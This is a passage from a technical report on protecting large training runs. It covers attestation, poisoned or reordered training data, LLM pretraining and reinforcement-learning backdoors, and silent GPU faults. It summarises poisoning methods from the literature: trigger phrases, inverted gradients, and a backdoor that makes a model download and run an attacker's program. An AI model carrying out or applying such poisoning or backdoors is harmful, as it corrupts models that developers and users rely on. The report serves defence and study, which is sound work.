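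A training operator could make a worker's access depend on passing such checks. For a different application, Thomas and colleagues suggest that the verifier issue a short-lived certificate after each successful check. Worker 17 would then lose its connection to the other workers soon after failing a check. Short-lived credentials based on boot measurements alone can't ensure this.

### Recording the training program's behavior

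*Sentinel*, a system from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, monitors the training program itself. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own private data and send updates to a central server. Sentinel adds instructions to the training program that record its control flow, meaning the sequence of jumps, function calls and returns it makes. A recorder in a protected part of the device's processor stores this record. At the end of each round, the device signs

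H(control-flow record, variable record, model update, challenge)

The server compares the control flow with the paths the program should follow and discards the update if they don't match. The challenge is new in each round and serves as a nonce.

Checking control flow alone would miss many attacks. In the one-weight example, changing w from 1 to 1.2 changed the gradient from −1.5 to −1.0, but the program executed the same instructions in the same order. An attacker could also change the labels in a batch or the learning rate without adding a jump. Security researchers call these data-only attacks, and an ordinary numerical program is vulnerable to them because most of its values don't affect which instruction runs next.

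For this reason, Sentinel also records how the program uses important variables. It makes the training data and settings read-only before training begins. The weights, gradients and loss have to change, so the server checks that each change came from the proper step. For example, only the optimizer may update the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack in simulations with 100 devices and two sets of small images. One redirected the program to a malicious optimizer, and the other replaced the finished update with a harmful one. Backdoor attacks had a 0% success rate with Sentinel in all eight tests, compared with 8.4% to 70.5% with plain averaging. Some defenses that look for unusual updates did worse than plain averaging. With Krum, one of these defenses, the backdoor worked more than 97% of the time in every test.

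The results are less clear for attacks meant only to damage the model. Zhang and colleagues state that Sentinel achieved the highest accuracy, but their figures show several exceptions. In one test, Krum reached 88.5% accuracy and Sentinel 67.4%. The attacks also came from the team that built the system, and none was meant to deceive the recorder.

On Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training take 8.7% to 20% longer, depending on the model and the amount of data. The same slowdown would add 5 to 12 days to a 60-day run. Memory use rose by less than 1%, and the server took at most about 6 milliseconds to check a record.

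Those figures might not hold on worker 17, because it uses GPUs, while the Raspberry Pis computed their gradients on the CPU. A recorder on the CPU could confirm that the program launched the right GPU routines but not what happened inside them. Sentinel also relies on privileged software to enforce its memory rules, so an attacker who controls the kernel might get around it. It does not directly defend against induced hardware faults either. A fault that flips a bit in a weight changes only data, without any instruction making the change, so the server may find no improper step.

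### Regular restarts

Regular restarts can limit the damage even if the operator never detects the attacker. Restarting worker 17 clears its memory, reloads its software and produces new boot measurements, so a change that exists only in memory lasts no longer than the time between restarts. A daily ten-minute restart takes up about 0.7% of the running time, or ten hours over 60 days.

| Restart interval | Share of time lost | Most gradients an intruder can affect before a restart |
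|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% | 60,420 |
| One day | 0.7% | 8,580 |
| Six hours | 2.8% | 2,100 |
| One hour | 16.7% | 300 |

The operator could restart all 1,024 workers together, or restart a few at a time and let spare machines take their places. With daily restarts, about seven workers would be out of service at any moment, so eight spares would be just enough.

The verifier has to confirm that each restart happened. An attacker who controls the kernel could ignore the command to restart, and the old register values would still pass. TPM 2.0 chips count their resets and include the count in each signed quote, so the verifier can require a higher count every day. If the worker's keys also expire daily, a machine that hasn't restarted drops out of the training run.

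A restart ends the attacker's current access but doesn't fix the flaw that allowed it. If the attack came from a malicious file of saved weights, worker 17 may open the same file again when it resumes training. An automated attack over the network could succeed again within minutes, and the figures in the table would then apply to every interval of the run. A backdoor in the management controller also survives, since restarting the server doesn't replace the controller's firmware.

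Restarting a worker also doesn't undo changes to the model's weights, because training continues from the last saved copy. If worker 17 sent altered gradients for most of day 3, they were averaged into the update and changed every worker's weights before worker 17 restarted. Removing their effect would require going back to weights saved before the break-in.

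## Poisoned data loaded faithfully by attested code

Suppose premises 1 to 4 hold for worker 17, so the approved training program is intact in memory on day 40. The program still computes its gradient from whatever data the storage system delivers. Someone who controls that system, or who wrote some of the documents in the training set, can influence the gradient without changing any code or boot measurement.

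### Which gradients data can produce

Intact code does restrict this attacker. An attacker who controls the program can send any vector at all, but one who controls only the data can send only the gradients that the program computes from inputs it accepts:

reachable gradients = { P(θ_t, B, s_t, c) : B is any batch the program accepts }

For neural networks, the gradients that an attacker can produce with poisoned data can be a small part of all possible gradients. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) point out in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that a 32-by-32-pixel color image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical model has weights. A gradient has one entry per weight, so an attacker who adjusts one image cannot set all the entries independently.

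The restriction can disappear in a simple model. For example, a linear model with two weights, w = (1, 2), predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With the loss ½(w·x − y)², its gradient is (w·x − y)x. An attacker who wants the gradient (3, −1) can use the example x = (3, −1) with y = 0, because w·x − y = (3 − 2) − 0 = 1, which makes the gradient equal to x. The same method produces any gradient g if the attacker sets x = g and y = w·g − 1.

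Input checks partly restore the restriction. If the program rejects any x with an entry outside −1 to 1, the attacker can still get the gradient (3, −1) from x = (1, −1/3) and y = −8/3, because a larger prediction error makes up for the smaller x. If the program also requires y to be between 0 and 1, the longest gradient the attacker can get in that direction is (4/3, −4/9), which is less than half as long as (3, −1).

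### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that under certain conditions an attacker loses nothing by having only data to work with. Their setting is personalized federated learning, in which each user n has a model θ_n fitted to their own data D_n, and a global model ρ links the users. Training minimizes

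Σₙ [ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + R(ρ, θ_n) ]

L_n is the loss of user n's model on that user's data, and R is a penalty that grows as the user's model moves away from the global one. The theorem has four conditions:

- Every L_n is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The learning rate is constant.
- R is one of three standard distance penalties.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data will, with high probability, get a model as close as they like to the one their data reflects. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning.

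The theorem states that, for any target model, an attacker can move the global model to the target with a convergent sequence of gradients if and only if, for any margin of error, some dataset brings the global model within that margin of the target. The proof relies on the fact that a convergent sequence of gradients has the same final effect as the attacker reporting one fixed personal model. By the fourth condition, the attacker can get the system to learn that model by supplying enough data labeled according to it.

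Worker 17 doesn't meet these conditions, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex and all the workers share one model. The theorem also concerns where training ends up, not a single step. But Farhadkhani and colleagues also point out that data poisoning is harder to detect than a false gradient, because poisoners can hand over their entire dataset and prove that they carried out the expected computation on it. This applies to any attested worker, since attestation supplies this kind of proof and a poisoner would pass it.

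### Gradient inversion on neural networks

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether data can do as much damage as false gradients when the model is a neural network. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Their method comes from privacy research, where gradient inversion means reconstructing someone's private training data from the gradient it produced. Here, the attacker starts from a harmful gradient and looks for images that would produce it. At every training step, the attacker does the following:

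1. Estimate the honest gradient from a separate set of similar images.
2. Calculate a harmful gradient. The most effective version starts from the honest average and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's usual variation, so that the result does not stand out.
3. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images until their gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one, while keeping every pixel value valid.
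4. Add the images to the batch.

With the plain update rule described earlier, poisoned images that made up 1% of each batch caused three of four runs to diverge, leaving models no better than random guessing, even though every poisoned image was a valid input. Multi-Krum, a defense that averages only gradients that lie close together, also failed when 5% of the batch was poisoned.

The results were much weaker with Adam, an update rule that rescales the gradient and so limits how far one step can move the weights. False gradients at a level of 1% still reduced the model to guessing, but poisoned images only slowed its training. With 20% of each batch poisoned, the model's best validation accuracy was 62.1%, reached on its 22nd pass over the data, compared with 67.1% on its fourth pass without poison. Developers usually train large language models with Adam or a similar rule, so the collapse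 caused by 1% poisoned data may not carry over to them. The attack also weakened when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones.

In the running example, one of 1,024 equal shards supplies about 0.1% of each batch, so an attacker would need to control about ten shards to reach 1%. An attacker who controlled a storage server that feeds all the workers could exceed that.

### What an attacker on the storage server knows

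In these experiments, the attacker knows the model's current weights and recalculates the poison for them at every step. An attacker who controls only a storage server can't see the current weights, which are in the workers' memory. The attacker might learn older weights, because training programs regularly save copies, often to the same storage. If worker 17's run saves a copy every hour, the latest one is up to 360 steps old. Workers also load batches ahead of time, so the attacker has to prepare the poison for weights that don't exist yet.

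The attack can fail if the attacker designs the poisoned example using out-of-date weights. The example x = (3, −1), y = 0 produces the gradient (3, −1) when w = (1, 2). If the first weight has since fallen to 0.5, then w·x = −0.5 and the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), which pushes the model in the opposite direction. An extreme label makes the gradient less sensitive to changes in the weights. With x = (0.3, −0.1) and y = −9.9, the gradient is (3, −1) for the old weights and about (2.96, −0.99) for the new ones. But a range check on y would reject that example, and extreme labels aren't available with a language model, since its labels are tokens from a fixed list.

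An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still lower a model's accuracy, at least in a small network. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) drove their own copy of a model into a state where many of its units were likely to stop responding, then used gradient inversion to make 200 images that would push a model toward that state. They added the images to the 60,000 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a separate model with its own random starting weights and a shuffled data order. After five passes through the data, its accuracy was about 86–88% in most tests, compared with 96% without the poison. Each test was a single run, and in a few the model recovered almost completely. The attack doesn't let the attacker choose a particular gradient.

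The operator can protect the weights by encrypting saved copies with a key that only attested workers receive. This makes attacks that depend on the current weights harder, but it doesn't hinder backdoors, which an attacker can plant without knowing anything about the weights.

### Backdoors in pretraining data

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses mostly web text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. They implanted four behaviors: producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, repeating a confidential prompt, complying with harmful requests, and preferring one product over another or a false claim over a true one. All except complying with harmful requests survived later training on clean example answers and preferences. The gibberish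 behavior survived even when the poison made up 0.001% of the data.

However, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document was the beginning of an ordinary text followed by a trigger and random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

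Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic later training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) implanted a more dangerous response, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of an organization with that name. With 32 attempts per request, the model with 4 billion weights issued the command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 51.9% for the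 model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

Lowering a model's overall quality takes more poisoned data than planting a simple backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text follows a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. The attacker therefore has to poison a significant share of the corpus however large it grows, whereas the number of documents needed for a simple backdoor barely changes.

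The poisoned documents behind a backdoor directly affect very few gradients. The 1,024 workers send about 531 million gradients in 60 days. If the run uses each document once and doesn't split any document between workers, 250 poisoned documents contribute directly to at most 250 of those gradients, and at least 774 workers never process a poisoned document.

Those 250 gradients are correct if the poisoned documents were already in the corpus when the developer approved it, because the documents are then part of the batch worker 17 was meant to process. If someone added them after approval, the gradients are incorrect because the documents are not part of the intended batch.

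### Reordering clean data

An attacker can also influence training without adding or changing any data, because the order of the examples affects the result. In the earlier one-weight model, w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A has x = 2 and y = 3, and example B has x = 1 and y = 2. If the program trains on A first, w goes from 1 to 1.2 to 1.28. If it trains on B first, w goes from 1 to 1.1 to 1.26. For this model, the result of training on A and then B is

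w − η(g_A + g_B) + η²·h_B·g_A

g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weight, and h_B is the rate at which B's gradient changes with w. The first two terms are the same in either order. The last term becomes η²·h_A·g_B when B comes first, and the attacker exploits that difference over thousands of steps.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). They list several places where an attacker could change the order, including the disk, the operating system's file handling and the manager of a distributed storage system. Their attacker doesn't need to know the weights. During the first pass over the data, they train a substitute model on the same batches, then rank the examples by that model's losses. The table gives the best test accuracy under four ways of using that ranking. AGNews is a collection of news articles,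 and CIFAR-100 is a collection of images in 100 classes.

| What the attacker changes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| The order of the batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Which examples share a batch | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The figures in the last row overstate the models' accuracy under attack because they record each model's best accuracy, which came during the first pass, before the attack began. The image models' accuracy then fell to about that of random guessing.

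Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images by selecting images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker knew the weights and 68% when they used a substitute model, though results varied widely between runs. With altered images, it worked 99% of the time.

A more limited reordering has much less effect. When Li and colleagues placed 100 chosen digits at the start of training and left the other 59,900 alone, accuracy after five passes was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. Neither team tested the pretraining of a large language model. Such a run may read most documents only once, so an attacker could not use a first pass to observe the data. But an attacker who controls the storage server already has the data and could rank it in advance.

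### Choosing the seed

Training programs usually shuffle their data with a random number generator, so anyone who chooses the seed influences the order. Suppose an attacker wants six particular documents to fall in the last tenth of the run, so that little clean training follows them. About one random order in a million does this, so the attacker can expect to find a suitable seed after trying about a million. The approved program then shuffles the data faithfully with that seed.

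Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found that some machine-learning frameworks seed their random number generators from a fixed string or the system clock, which an attacker might predict or control. The seed can determine the starting weights as well as the order of the data. They built a tool that replaces insecure random functions in PyTorch. The slowdown is moderate if the tool follows fixed rules and large if it also tests the numbers statistically.

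*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that flips selected bits in a random number generator's output and is very hard to detect with the usual test suite. This attack changes the generator's code, so a boot report that covers the library would reveal it. A badly chosen seed leaves the code unchanged, so the developer has to rule it out by fixing the seed in advance and making sure that the worker uses it.

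### A signed manifest with a committed order

The hash trees that protect software on a disk can also protect training data. In a design from *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the tree covers the hashes of the training data and the list of examples in each batch, and the trainer signs the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies the idea to audio recordings. Each leaf of the tree is a hash of a recording's identifier, label and files, so the root covers the labels as well as the audio. The trainer checks the root before loading anything and stops if it doesn't match.

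A check made only at the start leaves a gap, because a storage server could deliver the approved data for the check and different data later. Worker 17's loader should therefore check each block when it reads it and train on the same bytes it has just checked. The full procedure could work like this:

1. The developer fixes the corpus, builds the hash tree and then draws a random number r.
2. The seed is H(root ∥ r). A public shuffling rule turns it into an order for the whole run.
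3. The developer puts the root, the seed, the settings and the hash of the starting weights into the measured image, so the boot report covers them.
4. At each step, the loader works out which examples belong to worker 17's batch and requests those blocks, together with the neighboring hashes it needs to recompute the root.
5. If a block doesn't match, the worker stops.

For a corpus of a billion blocks, the loader needs about 30 hashes per block, or 960 bytes. With one-megabyte blocks, this adds about 0.1% to the data it reads. The developer could also put only a public key in the image and sign the list of data separately, which avoids building a new image for every dataset. But a storage attacker could then supply an older list with a valid signature, perhaps one from before the developer removed some poisoned documents. To prevent this, the loader would also have to check a version number.

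*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed deriving the seed from the data so that outsiders could check a developer's account of its training data. With the toy rule 7a + b, the earlier tree has the root 10, and with r = 5 the seed is 75. Changing the third block makes the root 17 and the seed 23, which gives an unrelated order. Drawing r after fixing the corpus also prevents contributors from predicting where in the run their documents will appear.

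This procedure defeats the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues regardless of what the attacker knows about the weights. Their poison has to match the model's weights at the step that trains on it, and those weights don't exist yet when the developer fixes the corpus. In 2023, Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make examples that produce a chosen gradient regardless of the model's weights. The digits that damaged a separately trained model in 2026 come closer to doing this, but they only caused a general loss of accuracy.

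Checking the data as it loads is also more sensitive than checking afterwards. Choi and colleagues test whether saved copies of a model have memorized the declared data, using about 1.3% as much compute as training, but they acknowledge that their method misses small additions and backdoors. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to prove that a run used certain data and did not use other data. For detecting 250 swapped documents, a hash check at loading is simpler, since it detects even a single changed byte.

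The manifest can't list the weights that the run produces, so the workers would have to sign the hash of each saved copy for use after a restart. To show which batch went into a particular gradient, a worker would also have to record its data at every step. Existing tools don't yet cover a large cluster. *Atlas* (2025), for example, uses trusted hardware to record where a model's data and code came from, but leaves coordination across several training machines to future work.

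### Poison in the approved corpus

A manifest fixes the contents of the corpus, including any poison already in it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows poisoned text from web pages through crawling and filtering to the trained model, and notes that training sets are too large for people to examine. Signing each document wouldn't solve the problem either. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend training only on signed data but warn that people whose identity is known can also supply misleading data to promote their views or products.

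Filtering before approval catches some poison, but the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments are hard to filter. They state the trigger rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair, rather than imitating a conversation in which a model obeys the trigger. A filter therefore can't find them by looking for a conversation format.

The manifest is still useful after someone discovers the poison. Because the document order is fixed, the developer can calculate the step at which the run first used a poisoned document, and therefore how far back to go for clean weights.

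### Data generated during training

In reinforcement learning, a manifest can't list all the data, because the model produces much of it during the run. The model answers a prompt, a program scores the answer, and the gradient makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) reports that generating answers uses 80 to 84% of the GPUs in recent large runs. Choi and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, since nobody knows the data in advance.

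The developer can still hash the prompts and the scoring program. This matters because *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor that an attacker plants by poisoning only the prompts. The answers need a different check. The intended answers are whatever the right model produces from the right prompts, so worker 17 needs evidence of how each answer was produced.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, show what can happen without it. In their experiments, four machines shared their answers and one of the four was malicious. They used GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and gives each a relative score:

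relative score = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

If four answers earn the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets a relative score of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The score applies to every token of an answer, so when the malicious machine sent correct solutions with the phrase "All hail to the thief" inserted, training reinforced the phrase along with the mathematics. Within about 40 rounds, the honest machines' models used it in almost every answer. In other tests, about 90% of the answers included the equation 2 + 2 = 5, and over half the programs imported a library that an attacker could control.

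If the machines that generate answers are attested, each can sign its answers together with the prompt and the hash of the weights it used. Worker 17 would then accept only signed answers. This applies BIND's rule for genuine data to the model's answers.

Another option is to check the answers that untrusted machines send. Blagoev and colleagues had the honest machines recalculate how likely their own model was to produce each token, which exposes inserted phrases when all the machines have the same model. They also tried using a language model as a judge. Together, these defenses stopped every attack except one that submitted correct but needlessly long answers.

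*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a more compact method, in which the generating machine sends a 258-byte fingerprint of its internal calculations for every 32 tokens. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using the method to train a model on answers from untrusted machines, with checking up to 100 times as fast as generation.

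Both approaches confirm that the right model wrote the answer, but models increasingly use outside tools while they answer. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) first trained models on some poisoned examples that forwarded questions to a server the attacker controlled. They then applied reinforcement learning, keeping the prompts, the scoring program and the training program clean. At first, the models forwarded questions at most 0.2% of the time. Because the server returned correct answers, forwarding a question earned a higher reward, so reinforcement learning raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the training prompts, depending on the experiment.

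The attacker could then influence the model through the server's replies. In one test, the replies included an instruction to copy a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, and mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68% on questions outside the training set. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to copy the advertisement but still forwarded questions. The attack also depends on enough earlier poisoning, since the habit didn't grow when the share of poisoned examples was lower.

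In this attack, every program on worker 17 could match its approved hash, and every answer could carry a valid signature from the right model. The unapproved input is the server's reply, which reaches the model in the middle of an answer. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a related attack on reinforcement learning, in which a malicious simulator plants a backdoor without changing or seeing the rewards. The developer can put simulators and tools in the measured image and block all other network connections from the machines that generate answers. Lai and colleagues' attack would then fail, because it needs to reach the outside server during training. If the model must use the live web, the developer can record the replies but has no approved hashes to compare them with.

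## Hardware faults on an honest node

Premise 6 can fail even if the other five hold and nobody attacks worker 17. If a defective circuit in one of its GPUs gets a multiplication wrong without raising an error, the training program uses the wrong product and sends a wrong gradient. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

Some hardware defects date from manufacturing, and others develop as circuits age. Radiation can also cause a single error in a healthy chip. Servers use error-correcting memory, which protects stored data but can't detect a mistake made during a calculation. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates faults in a data-center GPU, points out that errors can also arise in logic without hardware protection.

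### One flipped bit

The damage depends on which bit is wrong. A number in the BF16 format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For ordinary numbers, these give

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

E and F are the whole numbers stored in the exponent and the fraction. For example, 0.75 is 2⁻¹ × 1.5, so E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and F is 64 (1000000). If 0.75 is one entry of worker 17's gradient, a single flipped bit has the following effects:

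| Flipped bit | New value | Shift in the average over 1,024 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.7539 | +0.000004 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | +0.0007 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | −0.0007 |
| Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | +2.5 × 10³⁵ |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit moves the entry to an adjacent BF16 value, a change about as large as a rounding error, so the gradient may still count as correct. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes the entry larger than all the others by dozens of orders of magnitude.

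*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for exponent bits. If the bits are numbered from 0 at the lowest, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. A flip that shrinks one entry can remove at most that entry's contribution from the average, but a flip that enlarges it can change the average by an almost unlimited amount.

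Many training programs limit such damage with gradient clipping, which scales down the whole averaged gradient if its length exceeds a set limit. But calculating the length requires squaring each entry, and the square of 2.5 × 10³⁵ is too large for single precision, so the program may get an infinite length. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that clipping then multiplies every entry by zero. In worker 17's run, this would discard the work of all 1,024 workers for that step, and the weights would move only by the momentum from earlier steps.

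### How often GPUs miscalculate

*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, cites two older figures. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's figure excludes faults that didn't interrupt the run.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added checks for hardware faults to training runs at ByteDance. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, and only three caused a visible training failure. In the running example, 1,024 workers with 8,192 GPUs run for 60 days, or 11.8 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate, the developer should expect about six incidents, five of them with no visible failure. The rate also depends on how well the operator removes faulty GPUs. ByteDance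 found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second, after it had removed many of the faulty GPUs.

All these incidents came from lasting defects in particular GPUs, but the defects didn't always show. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run gave a different loss.

A GPU can also become defective long after installation. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had exposed only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within two months and 40% after about a year. The GPUs' manufacturer suggested that heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. A GPU in worker 17 could therefore be sound on day 0 and defective on day 40.

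Such faults are easy to mistake for software bugs. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved weights. The loss jumped in only some of the runs, and at different steps. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same step in every run, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

### Faulty machines compared with healthy ones

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured what real faults do to a gradient, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on the same data on both. They also fixed the order of every calculation, so that healthy machines produced bit-identical results and any difference had to come from a fault.

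In one experiment, they trained a model of the size of Llama 3 8B and copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. Both machines therefore started each step from the same weights, as the definition of a correct gradient requires. For each faulty machine, they recorded the largest relative error over the run:

largest value of ‖g_faulty − g_healthy‖ / ‖g_healthy‖

The worst machine reached 5.1%, two others reached 3.7%, and the remaining 12 stayed below 2%. If a developer had set the tolerance τ at 2% of the gradient's length to allow for rounding, 12 of the 15 defective machines would have passed every comparison. Exact reproducibility, which OPEN-1B achieved but with much slower training, would have exposed any machine whose gradient differed at all.

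Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate for up to 2,500 steps. The loss on the faulty machines stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted apart. On one machine, the weights matched exactly for 450 steps before diverging. The weights on most of the faulty machines drifted at similar speeds, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss determines how fast the paths separate.

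A fault that changes the course of training doesn't necessarily make the model worse. When Mistral 7B was fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than its answers changed when the training data was reordered. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. On two other machines, the loss jumped earlier and training recovered.

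These experiments used one machine at a time, so every gradient came from faulty hardware. In a run with 1,024 workers, the other 1,023 would dilute an error of 5.1% to about 0.005% of the average, if the gradients were of similar length and direction. But that run lasts 518,400 steps, so a fault has many more chances to occur when training is vulnerable to it. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study of real faulty hardware, found that the effect of corruption correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

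### Injected faults and repeated steps

Real faults come at unpredictable times, so other researchers create them deliberately. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions on a single GPU. In a model with 60 million weights, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss. Each training step calculates the loss in a forward pass and then the gradient in a backward pass. Faults in the backward pass did nearly all the lasting damage, because they went straight into the gradient.

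Their remedy is to repeat suspicious steps. The program tracks how far each update moves the weights. If that distance changes suddenly, especially while the gradient's length also jumps, it recalculates the step from the same weights and data. The table gives the final loss after 10,000 steps, with faults injected about once every 100 steps.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
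|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Monitoring slowed training by about 1% or less. Without it, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults far more often than they occur in practice. They also switched the injection off while repeating a step, whereas a GPU with a lasting defect might make the same mistake again.

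Xia and colleagues studied where in the network a fault does the most harm. For each token, a language model's attention operation compares a query vector with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much each one matters, then mixes their values accordingly. Faults in the values caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest error at the end of training, because they altered which tokens the model attended to and this affected later updates. In the backward pass, faults did similar damage almost everywhere.

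They combined three protections:

- The program calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It compares the size of other intermediate values with their size on the other workers, and repeats the step if one worker stands out.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradient by 2¹⁵ afterwards.

The multiplication works because of the exponent rule. A gradient entry of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent 107, or 01101011. Bit 4 is 0, so a flip there makes the entry 65,536 times too large. Multiplying by 2¹⁵ raises the exponent to 122, or 01111010. Bit 4 is now 1, so the same flip makes the entry 65,536 times too small, which does much less harm.

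With all three protections, training took 1.65% longer for Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% longer for Qwen3-0.6B. Xia and colleagues injected faults at nearly every one of about 800 steps. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the fault-free loss. Small faults were harder to detect, and in a calibration test with ten corrupted values per fault, the comparison between workers detected 17 of 48 faults in Llama and 7 of 48 in Qwen. In this setting, the method of Altenbernd and colleagues slowed training by 11 to 12% and left a larger error in the final loss than the three protections did.

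The fingerprints also reveal a fault only if the two calculations give different results. Xia and colleagues assume that faults occur once and disappear, but every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed was a lasting defect. Those defects caused errors only intermittently, so repeating a calculation on the same GPU would often reveal them, but a defect that always gave the same wrong answer would go unnoticed.

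### What an attestation report could add

A GPU with a broken multiplier runs the same firmware as a working one, so both have the same measurement and can sign a valid report. Stronger signatures or a longer list of measured files wouldn't detect the fault, because it isn't in any file.

Manufacturers could add information about the hardware's condition to the attestation report. For example, the report could state whether error correction is on, so that a verifier could reject a worker with unprotected memory. It could also include a count of corrected memory errors. These counts help detect worn memory or deliberately induced memory errors, but they are little help in detecting faulty arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues found no telltale difference between defective and healthy GPUs in error-correction counts, status registers, clock speeds or temperature limits. Even memory faults can escape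 the counters. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that did not trigger error correction.

A signed self-test would be better evidence, because it tests the GPU's arithmetic. At boot, the GPU could multiply matrices with known products and sign a hash of its results, and the verifier would compare that hash with the expected one. This would expose a badly damaged chip. One of the GPUs Zheng and colleagues examined got every double-precision matrix product wrong.

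Most defective GPUs are harder to detect. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines that had corrupted training runs, and the diagnostics identified only two. This was a difficult sample, because all eight had passed stress tests before they entered the cluster. An earlier study at ByteDance reported that such diagnostics had a detection rate of about 70%. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs.

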